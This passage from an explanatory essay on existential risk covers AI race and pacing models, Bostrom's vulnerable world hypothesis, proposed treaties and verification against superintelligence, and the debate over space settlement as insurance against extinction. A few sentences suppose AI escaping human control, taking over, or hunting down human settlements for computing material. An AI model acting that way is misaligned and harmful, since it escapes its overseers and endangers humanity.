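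Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow companies to slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the fastest possible speed of development, and there is danger only while AI is ahead of it. In the simplest case, where that danger is a constant hazard λ, keeping level with safety is more profitable for both companies than racing if

λ > (1 − g) × the growth rate of profits when both race.

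If racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety advances at half the top speed of development, the limit is a hazard of 10% a year. Companies that care only about profit would therefore all race at a hazard of 9% a year, which gives an even chance of catastrophe within eight years. Over a range of hazards above the limit, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so companies may do either. Mutual racing stops being an equilibrium only at still higher hazards. Faster safety research helps, but companies may still race even when it nearly matches the top speed of development.

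In the same model, pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide new systems for a while before releasing them, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Knowing a rival's conduct makes restraint possible in this model because the other side can respond to it, whereas Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's ability made matters worse.

### Inventions as balls in an urn

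A race between two rivals is one of several ways technology can outpace society's ability to control it. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls have mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which he attributes to luck, and it cannot uninvent a technology once it has been drawn.

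Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and no world authority can reliably solve global problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them too. Bostrom thinks it unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not argue that it is true. He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

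| Type | Source of the danger | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have reasons to take a devastating step | A nuclear first strike that leaves the enemy unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight harm | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of three |
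| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into another form of matter |

Control of nuclear weapons has depended heavily on physics. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Had it taken only household materials, a ban on the research would eventually have failed, because scientists elsewhere would have rediscovered the method. Type 0 is also realistic. Scientists expected the Castle Bravo test in 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute.

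Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restrict technology, change people's motives, police much more effectively, or govern globally. He finds limited promise in the first two. Ending invention everywhere is unrealistic, and by his definition would itself be an existential catastrophe. Narrower limits can help against particular dangers. For example, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. But a general defence against type 1 dangers would take "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some cases set up before anyone invents the technology. Type 2 dangers need an authority that can hold states and companies to an agreement. An AI race belongs under type 2a, since developers have reasons to run a risk that falls on everybody. Neither surveillance nor global governance does much about type 0 dangers,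 where even fully coordinated decision-makers would go ahead by mistake.

### The danger of lasting tyranny

A system that could catch every would-be mass murderer could also catch every dissident. If a world government with such powers became tyrannical, its subjects might never be able to remove it, and there would be no foreign country to help them or offer a better example. Such a permanent tyranny is an existential catastrophe by Greaves's definition.

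Bostrom sets a lower bar for the disasters he wants to prevent. He defines devastation as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. Suppose that, without surveillance, devastation has a 50% chance of happening, and that one in 20 such disasters would be permanent. The existential risk is then 2.5%. A surveillance state that removed that risk entirely, but had a 5% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, would double the existential risk while making recoverable catastrophes much rarer. If the feared weapon would kill everyone, accepting a 5% risk of permanent tyranny to remove a 50% risk of extinction would be worthwhile.

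Bostrom replies to sceptics that even people who distrust surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if that were necessary to stop the destruction of whole regions. They might well, but their consent under threat would not make the system easier to dismantle afterwards. Bostrom says his argument doesn't settle whether such powers are desirable. It best supports preparing limited measures against specific dangers, because these require much less power over innocent people.

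### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even when nobody is greedy or malicious. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear weapons, someone who opposes the ban on physics research publishes the secret because they sincerely believe the benefits outweigh the risks. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an action to happen too often when any one member of a group can take it alone. The member who is most optimistic about the action then decides for everyone, and is also the most likely to have overestimated its value.

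Suppose ten laboratories are each considering an experiment that is in fact too dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%.

With 50 laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead with the experiment is over 99%. If ten laboratories instead agreed to act only when at least six judged the experiment safe, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. Real laboratories share evidence and assumptions, so their errors are not independent and voting protects them less than this.

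To avoid the unilateralist's curse, well-meaning laboratories need only a rule that each defers to the group's judgement, whereas laboratories in a race need different incentives. The same arithmetic can make restraint last too long when any one member can block an action. If ten governments must all approve the end of a pause, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, a justified restart is blocked 65% of the time.

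### The calls to slow AI in 2026

In 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies began to ask publicly for the coordination needed in these models. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that Anthropic suggested "a global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause development, loosely based on treaties limiting intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and would need a credible way to show they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. In China, an analysis published by Fudan University described the proposal as part of a safety narrative that strengthens Anthropic's market position, and concluded that such an arrangement would need both the United States and China.

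At the start of September, Anthropic temporarily changed its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. Later that month, Amodei published an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. Some American critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. Others had long argued that if one side slowed, a rival would press ahead.

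On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he still considers a full stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and a ban on training or releasing models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

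Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and the world gains little time if they carry on. METR, a non-profit that examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI.

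The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock market filing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The same objection applies to Anthropic's new rule of waiting 14 days before using a frontier model in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes the more basic criticism that by competing at the front to set a good example, Anthropic also pushes other laboratories to race towards superintelligence.

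### A risk ceiling with a deadline

Pacing proposals are usually meant to keep the danger below some limit without letting a rival take the lead. Gan's model of risk ceilings, the source of the earlier example of a 12-month pause, tests whether one rule can do both. The rule must keep the hazard for each of three companies at or below about 1.6% a month. It must also delay no level of capability by more than 12 months, because a rival is thought to need about a year to catch up.

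Without any safety research, the hazard from operating the final system would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it nearly six times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 30 with the permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short, and no rule can meet both the hazard ceiling and the limit on delay.

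Under one policy that can keep them, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so this path takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research. The policy works if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and receive nothing for the first two and a half years.

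Most of the important inputs are judgements. As in the earlier example, the 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the figure for how productive safety research is. The AI Futures Project also supplied the 18 months, the number of companies and the rival's year. Gan assumed that computing power doubles every six months and that state risk and transition risk each make up half the danger. Gan also cites forecasts much lower than 75%, including one of 25% for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The 8% therefore depends on all the judgements being right and the company obeying the rule.

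The model also omits the rival. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan adds a second country that keeps racing and finds that a monthly ceiling on the leader can raise worldwide risk even as it lowers the leader's own. The ceiling slows the leader late in the process, when the follower can catch up by building highly capable systems with less care.

### How long an agreement stays verifiable

An agreement between the two countries could avoid this, if each could catch the other cheating in time. Gan assumes that the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stopped, those ideas would run out, and the follower would need about 12 months to catch up, which is how long the leader would have to discover a secret programme and respond.

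The time a secret programme would need to catch up shrinks during a pause because both countries keep adding chips. It could catch up in 8.6 months after one year of compliance, and in 5.7 months after two.

Monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. In the game described earlier, a cheat gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time and 1.0 if the other side discovers the programme and resumes the race. With a 32% chance of discovery, cheating is worth

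0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5,

the same as complying. The less time there is, the more intensive and expensive the monitoring must be to reach 32%. Neither country will pay more for it than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause. With Gan's assumed costs, the two conditions conflict once the available time falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months of pause. If both countries commit to the same verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8. Doubling the cost makes it impossible from the start.

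These periods would be far too short for the five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, that the AI Futures Project has proposed. But they rest on invented payoffs and on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's own simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that cheated would overtake the waiting leader, yet the leader would still finish first after restarting. Limits on chip production would also lengthen the periods, because growth in computing power shortens them. A 32% chance of discovery, however, means that 68% of attempts to cheat would go undetected, and a government that fears extinction would want a much higher chance of discovery than the calculation about incentives requires.

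### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a long halt might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The paper estimates that a halt by the United States alone might gain six months, and a halt by the United States and China without wider enforcement perhaps two years.

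The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban training on a scale that developers have already reached. People could keep using existing AI systems. Coalition governments would locate AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and prohibit anyone from keeping chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

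Chips are easier to control than ideas. The treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect, because better methods let developers build stronger systems with the same computing power. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other means. This part of the treaty comes closest to the policing in Bostrom's vulnerable world, and it would have to grow if progress reduced the number of chips needed.

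Scher and colleagues believe that the treaty would work if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge that countries lack the political will and that advances in AI could weaken the treaty. They accept that it would mean forgoing benefits, giving up the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets and opening some paths to authoritarian rule. They think the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, since advanced AI could give governments powerful tools for surveillance and propaganda.

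### How a pause can backfire

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could do harm. Four of them could result from campaigning alone. If warnings go unheeded and nothing terrible happens, those who gave them lose credibility. Campaigning can also radicalise some people and polarise everyone else, provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers, or convince governments that AI is a strategic prize worth racing for. Bostrom grants that campaigns may also help, for instance by winning funding for safety research as a milder alternative to a pause. Roussel and colleagues go further and count public warnings among the signs that fear of losing control is growing. In their model, this fear makes a moratorium stable.

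Pausing in the wrong places creates other dangers. Work may move underground or to less cooperative countries. An exemption for national security would shift it into the military, where there is less openness and more interest in weapons. Countries that sign an agreement may cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Scher and colleagues address these dangers by proposing a worldwide treaty, with chip inspections, that would bind governments as well as companies. This is a good reply to the objection that a pause merely relocates the danger, but it requires the most demanding form of agreement.

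That form makes another risk on the list more serious, that the apparatus needed to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. Counting chips in large data centres threatens liberty far less than watching everyone. The danger would increase if a pause lasted until ordinary computers could run dangerous systems, an extreme case that Bostrom mentions.

A pause could also waste effort or damage the economy. Badly designed rules may produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real risks. A recession could make people more pessimistic and more willing to fight over what they have. A pause would also leave the world exposed to other dangers, including those from existing AI, that better systems might have reduced. Scher and colleagues reply that a halt would reduce several of those dangers, such as the misuse of more powerful models and mass unemployment.

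The remaining objections concern timing. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. A pause could also create a compute overhang or never end. Bostrom prefers to wait until the dangerous system exists, when safety research can achieve the most. Scher and colleagues want to act before chips spread and AI begins to speed up its own development, because verification may then become impossible. Both points are sound, but they conflict, because governments might no longer be able to enforce a pause by the time researchers would learn the most from it.

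Bostrom thinks the least harmful pause is one in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, but with today's small leads it could last only a few months. If American and Chinese projects were evenly matched, he suggests that both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres stood idle. Gan's model suggests that the inspections would have to be intensive, because evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to a secret advance.

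## Whether to settle space

Unlike pausing AI development, which gives up time, staying on Earth gives up the chance of a second home that might survive if Earth did not. Advocates of space settlement see that home as insurance against extinction, but Deudney thinks building it would create worse dangers than it guards against. Both sides want humanity to survive, but they disagree about which disasters would reach a distant settlement and which ones it might cause.

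### The insurance argument

In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (2023), the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb states the case for settling space in three premises. A disaster can wipe out humanity, or civilisation, only if it reaches every group of people. It is much less likely to reach them all if the groups are independent, so that a disaster in one place need not cause one elsewhere. Self-sustaining settlements in space would be independent in this way. Settling space would therefore make extinction much less likely.

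How much less likely depends on how many of the risks are shared. Let l be the chance that a local disaster destroys any one world in a century, c the chance of a disaster that destroys all of them, and n the number of worlds. If local disasters are independent, the chance of losing everyone in a century is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − lⁿ).

Suppose the local risk is 2% and the shared risk 8%. With Earth alone, the chance of extinction is 1 − 0.92 × 0.98, or about 9.8%. With a second world, it is 1 − 0.92 × 0.9996, or about 8.0%. If the two risks were swapped, the second world would reduce the chance of extinction far more.

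| Number of worlds | Local risk 2%, shared risk 8% | Local risk 8%, shared risk 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.84% | 9.84% |
| 2 | 8.04% | 2.63% |
| 3 | 8.00% | 2.05% |

The second world removes most of the local risk, but no number of worlds can bring the total below the shared risk. Gottlieb accepts this limit, which he takes from Ord. The benefit could also easily disappear. In this example, humanity would be no safer than before if settling the second world raised the shared risk from 8% to 9.8%.

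### Which disasters a settlement would survive

Distance protects well against disasters that ruin one planet's surface or atmosphere. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), Jordan Stone lists asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and runaway climate change as examples. Other dangers can spread between planets. Ord thinks disease, war and tyranny on one planet would make them somewhat more likely on others, and that AI beyond human control would probably reach every settlement.

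| Hazard | Would a self-sustaining Mars settlement survive? | Protection on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid impact | Yes | Tracking, deflection, food stores |
| Super-eruption | Yes | Food stores, food production without sunlight |
| Nuclear war | Yes, unless the fighting spread | Disarmament, food stores |
| Pandemic | Probably, if travel stopped in time | Isolated refuges, vaccines |
| Permanent tyranny | Perhaps, if Earth could not control it | Political safeguards |
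| AI beyond human control | Probably not | Safer development of AI |
| Nearby exploding star | Probably not | Deep shelters, perhaps |
| Vacuum decay | No | None |

(Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the structure of space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path.)

Distance protects best against disasters such as impacts, eruptions and nuclear war, but these are mostly the least likely to end humanity. AI accounts for more than half of the risk in Ord's estimate, and a second planet would do little to reduce that risk.

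### How soon a settlement could stand alone

A settlement that needed medicines and spare parts from Earth would not outlive Earth for long. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculates that a settlement of 1,000 people growing by 1% a year would need about 1.8 tonnes of new equipment per resident each year to replace worn machines and expand. Making that equipment locally would, by his calculation, raise the settlement's average electricity use from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

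Biology may be a harder obstacle than engineering. Nobody knows whether women can safely carry pregnancies in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, or whether children who grew up there would be fertile. Turyshev considers small production plants and habitats supplied from Earth realistic within 10 to 20 years, given steady funding, but says nobody can yet predict when a settlement would become fully independent.

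In an earlier paper, *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019), Gottlieb cites an estimate that a lasting colony needs about 5,000 people. At 1% growth a year, 1,000 settlers would take about 160 years to reach that number, though immigration could shorten this. Reusable rockets have already made transport easier by cutting launch costs about twentyfold. But Turyshev points out that cheap supplies from Earth give settlers less reason to learn to make things themselves.

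A space settlement can protect humanity only from disasters that happen after it is able to survive without Earth. Suppose there is a 1% chance, spread evenly over the next century, that a disaster will kill everyone on Earth. A settlement that was already independent, and had a 90% chance of surviving the disaster, would lower the risk of extinction by 0.9 percentage points. Turyshev calculates that the reduction would be 0.63 points if the settlement took 30 years to become independent, and only 0.27 points if it took 70.

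### Refuges on Earth

The philosopher Ian Stoner opposes colonising Mars because it would damage an object of great scientific interest. He argues that asteroid detection, seed banks and better stores of knowledge could protect humanity instead. He finds it hard to imagine an impact that would kill every human, and suggests that people, unlike the dinosaurs, could keep warm after one.

Gottlieb replies that asteroid detection works only against asteroids and that researchers have questioned how much refuges would help. He argues that a Mars colony would protect against more dangers, including pandemics. He takes 30% as a conservative estimate of the colony's chance of success and thinks this is high enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

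But even a badly damaged Earth would probably be easier to live on than Mars. Stone notes that hardly any disaster confined to one planet would make Earth less habitable than Mars. A shelter on Earth would still have Earth's gravity, air pressure and water. It would therefore be much easier to make livable than a settlement on Mars, although it must still keep out whatever is killing everyone else and hold enough people to start again.

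Suppose refuges had a 50% chance of saving a viable group from any local disaster. In the example with a 2% local risk and an 8% shared risk, they would cut the total risk from 9.84% to 8.92%. A Mars programme with a 30% chance of producing a perfectly reliable settlement would cut it to 9.29% on average. Refuges would therefore reduce the risk more, and they would almost certainly cost less. The 50% is an assumption, but the Mars programme would reduce the risk more only if the refuges' chance of success were below 30%.

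The comparison matters less if the two projects don't compete for money. Gottlieb cites Ord's suggestion that settling space might inspire people to spend more in total on survival. That could justify doing both, but not neglecting the cheaper protection.

### Whether settlement would end the time of perils

Some people expect existential risk to fall sharply once humanity lives on many worlds. Thorstad doubts that settlement would come soon enough or remove enough of the risk. If the risk is 20% a century, as in one of his examples, humanity has only a 51% chance of surviving three centuries and an 11% chance of surviving ten. Even if settlement removed every risk in Ord's estimate except AI, a risk of more than 8% a century would remain.

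In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Matthew Rendall (2024) answers that humanity could have a long future even if most settlements died. A hostile AI or a dangerous ideology can spread by radio only if somebody is listening. Some groups would leave Earth for religious or moral reasons, or for safety, and would deliberately cut off contact. If there were enough of these groups, a few might last indefinitely.

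Rendall's readers raised two good objections. The first was that an AI able to kill everyone on Earth could probably send machines after the other settlements, since a spacecraft can already reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall thought an AI would need strange motives to hunt down hermits, but wanting all available material for computing would be an ordinary motive. Another reader questioned his suggestion that some settlements might survive by giving up modern technology. That is possible on Earth, but people on Mars would need advanced machines to breathe.

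Rendall's argument is more convincing for a distant future with hundreds of settlements than for the next few centuries. It does not answer Thorstad's worry that humanity may not last long enough to build them. Rendall does not recommend expansion, because it might create dangers worse than the present ones.

### Deudney's case against expansion

Deudney argues against ambitious space expansion in *Dark Skies*. *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?* (Tony Milligan, 2024) quotes his verdict that such expansion is "deeply undesirable for humanity and the Earth for at least several centuries". Deudney describes six routes to disaster. Al Globus of the National Space Society, which campaigns for settlement, answered each in *Not so dark skies*, published in The Space Review.

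**War between worlds.** Deudney expects a violent frontier. Settlers who rarely met other groups might feel little for them, and a stronger group might exterminate a weaker one. Globus replies that space has enough energy and materials for everyone and that people in fragile habitats would avoid provoking their neighbours, but he admits that nobody can tell whether settlement would make war more or less likely. He argues more convincingly that a war is less likely to end humanity if people live in many places.

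Settling space might weaken limits on dangerous technologies. Governments on Earth that felt threatened from space might abandon nuclear arms treaties, and distant settlers might develop technologies that Earth had banned, such as superintelligence, which is Deudney's example. Gottlieb answers that settlers would have no reason to be careless, because a hostile superintelligence would threaten them too. The AI race on Earth suggests that they might be careless anyway, since companies and governments are already taking a risk that they share. Gottlieb argues more convincingly that people will probably build superintelligence, if they build it at all, before or alongside large settlements, so staying on Earth would not prevent it.

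**Tyranny on Earth.** A world government with no outside enemies would need little military power, but if armed settlements surrounded it, it might concentrate power to defend itself and become totalitarian. Globus objects that the totalitarian states of the twentieth century faced no greater threats than many countries that stayed free, and that North and South Korea developed very differently in similar circumstances. These cases show that an outside threat need not produce tyranny, but it could still make tyranny more likely.

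**New species.** People in space might evolve, or redesign themselves, until they no longer cared about ordinary humans. They might then want Earth for themselves. Globus points out that natural evolution is very slow and that people could use genetic engineering or implants on Earth as well. An attack from the outer solar system would also take years to arrive, giving Earth time to prepare.

Settling space would create more societies, which would develop more technologies, and one of those technologies might be deadly in a way nobody had foreseen. Globus accepts this but says people could have raised the same objection to flint arrowheads. He adds that a disaster would have to be much larger to destroy every settlement than to destroy Earth alone.

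The last danger Deudney describes is the use of asteroids as weapons. According to Globus, Deudney rates only the new species and the unknown dangers as existential threats and calls the others catastrophic or serious, although a permanent world tyranny would also be existential.

### What Deudney would give up and keep

Deudney would give up settling Mars and the asteroids and building very large structures in space, but would keep modest scientific missions and the satellites that monitor the climate and arms agreements. He also wants to reverse the military use of space. He counts long-range nuclear missiles as space technology because they pass through space, and concludes that the main effect of space activity so far has been to make nuclear war more likely. Globus compares this to blaming the car industry for tanks. Even if Deudney is right about the missiles, giving up settlement would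 not remove them.

Milligan doubts that governments could carry out such a programme without a very different political culture, however great the danger. He also fears a loss of knowledge, because planetary science would be weaker without large-scale equipment in space. Research on Venus, for example, helped scientists recognise the greenhouse effect on Earth. The second objection applies less to a ban on settlements than to a ban on infrastructure, because robots can do much of the research.

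The astronomer Ian Crawford, whom Milligan also discusses, proposes a federal world government to manage the dangers. Deudney rejects such concentrated authority because he fears what it could lead to.

### The asteroid deflection dilemma

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a system able to push an asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Because large impacts are rare, even a small chance of misuse could outweigh the benefit. The chance that an asteroid wider than one kilometre will hit Earth in the coming century is 1 in 120,000. A deflection system that removed this risk would still make the world less safe if the chance of somebody using it to cause such an impact were higher than 1 in 120,000.

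Deudney fears that settlement would make misuse more likely by creating hostile societies with experience of moving asteroids. Globus gives several reasons to think that asteroids make poor weapons:

- To make an asteroid miss Earth, it is enough to speed it up or slow it down by a few minutes. To make it hit, the attacker must predict its path very accurately.
- A large asteroid may not pass near a chosen target for hundreds of years.
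- The attacker would often have to start years or decades ahead, and astronomers tracking the asteroid would probably notice the change.
- Nuclear weapons are smaller, easier to steer precisely and easier to hide.

These points should ease worries about a government that wants to win a war, but less so about a group that wants to kill everyone, because a very large asteroid might do that while nuclear weapons would leave survivors. Globus concedes that routine asteroid mining could one day make accurate targeting practical, and that a spy inside a tracking organisation might hide an asteroid's change of course. He recommends several independent tracking systems. Gottlieb adds that defenders based around the solar system could reach a threatening asteroid sooner than defenders on Earth.

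Milligan expects the danger to peak and then decline, because the technology that makes an attack possible also helps people stop one. Deudney himself would allow deflection under shared control, so that no government or company could move an asteroid alone. Governments could also track asteroids now and build powerful deflection systems only when they found a threat. Astronomers can usually predict a large impact long in advance, although a comet could arrive with little warning.

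### Torres on fear between distant societies

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that expansion into space would lead to constant conflict and enormous suffering. In Torres's view, settlers in different places would develop different bodies, minds and values. Messages and police would take too long to travel between them for any common government to keep the peace. Each society would then have to fear attack from others that it could neither understand nor control. Torres compares the result to Thomas Hobbes's account of life without a state, where fear alone can be a reason to strike first.

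In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), the astronomer Milan Ćirković attacks nearly every step of the argument against settling space. He says people on Earth will also diverge as they change their bodies and minds with technology, and enemies on one planet can reach each other far more easily. In his view, an argument against diversity in space would therefore also justify suppressing diversity on Earth. He thinks attempts to impose uniformity have caused history's worst atrocities.

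Ćirković also expects beings that are no longer products of natural selection to lose the aggression that evolution gave us. This is his weakest reply, because Torres's societies need not be aggressive to fight. Two peaceful ones could attack each other if each believed the other was about to strike. Ćirković's point that interstellar plunder would never be profitable doesn't address such preemptive attacks either.

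Ćirković is more convincing about weapons. Torres imagines weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and as much energy as is contained in the mass of more than 3,000 suns. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), he adds that people already have weapons that could ruin the only planet they live on, and that this danger will remain as long as they live nowhere else.

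### Does distance make war harder?

Torres's argument depends on distance, and distance means very different things at different scales.

| From Earth to | One-way signal | Journey |
|---|---|---|
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | A few days |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | Several months |
| Pluto | About 5 hours | About 10 years |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 17 years at a quarter of the speed of light |

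Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who concludes from an analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires that a government can work if messages arrive within about three months and an army within about six. A message reaches Mars well within three months, and at favourable times an army could get there within six. Both would take far too long to reach even the nearest star. A common government is therefore possible in most of the solar system, where Deudney expects the wars, but not among the stars.

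Distance makes conquest harder because defenders have time to prepare and attackers must bring everything with them. It may also remove reasons to fight. Rendall cites the theory that South American countries have fought few wars partly because barriers such as the Amazon keep them apart. Deudney replies that fast enough weapons would cancel out the distance, and pictures scattered islands armed with hydrogen bombs. He thinks lasers could strike across the inner solar system as quickly as missiles now cross the Earth. One of Rendall's readers cites an estimate that, against a target that can react, a laser is effective only up to about one light-second, slightly less than the distance to the Moon.

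Settling space would have a more mixed effect on deterrence. A nuclear missile can cross the Earth in about half an hour, so leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. An attack from Mars would take months to arrive, leaving time to check for a false alarm. But deterrence also requires knowing whom to punish, and it might be impossible to tell who had nudged an asteroid toward its target decades earlier. A settlement that a single hole could destroy might also not survive to strike back, so its enemies would be tempted to strike first, and it would have a reason to do the same.

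Distance probably makes war between planets less likely than war between neighbours on Earth, but it offers little protection in the space between Earth and the Moon. Many of the first settlements would probably be there, within reach of fast weapons and too dependent on Earth to survive its loss.

### Kovic and the quality of life in space

In 2021, Marko Kovic surveyed the risks of space colonisation, focusing mainly on suffering. He uses the term "aberration risks" for harms that could not happen if everyone stayed on Earth. In one of his scenarios, ten billion people on Earth live about as well as people do today. But two billion on Venus have chronic lung disease after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and 500,000 on Mars have weak muscles and bones and radiation damage. He also worries about "reactionary colonies" with oppressive values.

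Gottlieb replies that if these people's lives are still worth living, most moral theories would rank this future above one in which they never exist. He suggests that people who are unsure ask themselves how many happy people a world would need to contain before they would create it, if 100 others in it would suffer extremely. The higher the number, the more weight they give to suffering. Someone who thinks suffering counts five times as much as an equal amount of happiness should want to extend the human future only if they expect it to hold more than five times as much happiness as suffering.

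Ćirković objects that Kovic relies on a minority view in ethics that puts preventing suffering first. He also argues that it is arrogant to judge people centuries from now by present-day politics. But someone can share Kovic's concern without holding that minority view, because children born in a colony would not have chosen its dangers and might have no way to leave.

Kovic wants rules for settlement in place "before it is too late". Ćirković calls this demagoguery and asks what it would be too late for. One plausible answer is that it would be too late to secure rights for a settlement's residents and limits on its weapons. Governments on Earth can insist on these while the settlement needs supplies from Earth, but it can ignore their demands once it no longer does.

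### When more worlds add danger

The insurance formula treats the shared risk as fixed, but every new society might cause a disaster that spreads to the others. Suppose each world has a 2% chance per century of a local disaster that kills everyone on it, and a 0.1% chance per century of starting one that kills everyone everywhere. With n worlds, the chance of losing everyone in a century is 1 − 0.999ⁿ × (1 − 0.02ⁿ).

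| Number of worlds | Chance of losing everyone in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.24% |
| 3 | 0.30% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |

With these invented figures, having two worlds is safest, and having 22 is more dangerous than having one. The first few settlements provide nearly all the insurance, but the number of actors who could cause a catastrophe keeps growing as settlements are added.

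Stone makes this argument about settling the galaxy. He lists dangers that might destroy a civilisation of any size, including self-replicating machines that hunt down life, hostile superintelligence and vacuum decay. If 100 million star systems each had a one-in-a-billion chance per century of starting such a disaster, there would be an even chance of one within about 700 years. Stone concludes that a governing system able to see and stop every such attempt must exist before the first interstellar mission leaves. He admits that this sounds authoritarian and that the system's powers would resemble those of a god.

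Stone's argument depends on unsettled physics. He guesses that there is a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible, and a 20% chance for strange matter, a hypothetical substance that converts ordinary matter on contact. Self-replicating machines are more plausible, but other systems could defend themselves against them. One reader replied that if probes left in many directions at close to the speed of light, no disaster could reach them all, though most of civilisation might still be lost. Stone therefore makes a better case for agreeing on rules before people leave the solar system than for never leaving it.

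Ćirković would add that if humans stay home and other intelligent species exist, one of them may settle the galaxy instead, and it may not be friendly. But nobody has found any sign of such a species, and a delay of a few centuries would matter little compared with the time it takes to settle a galaxy.

### What waiting would cost

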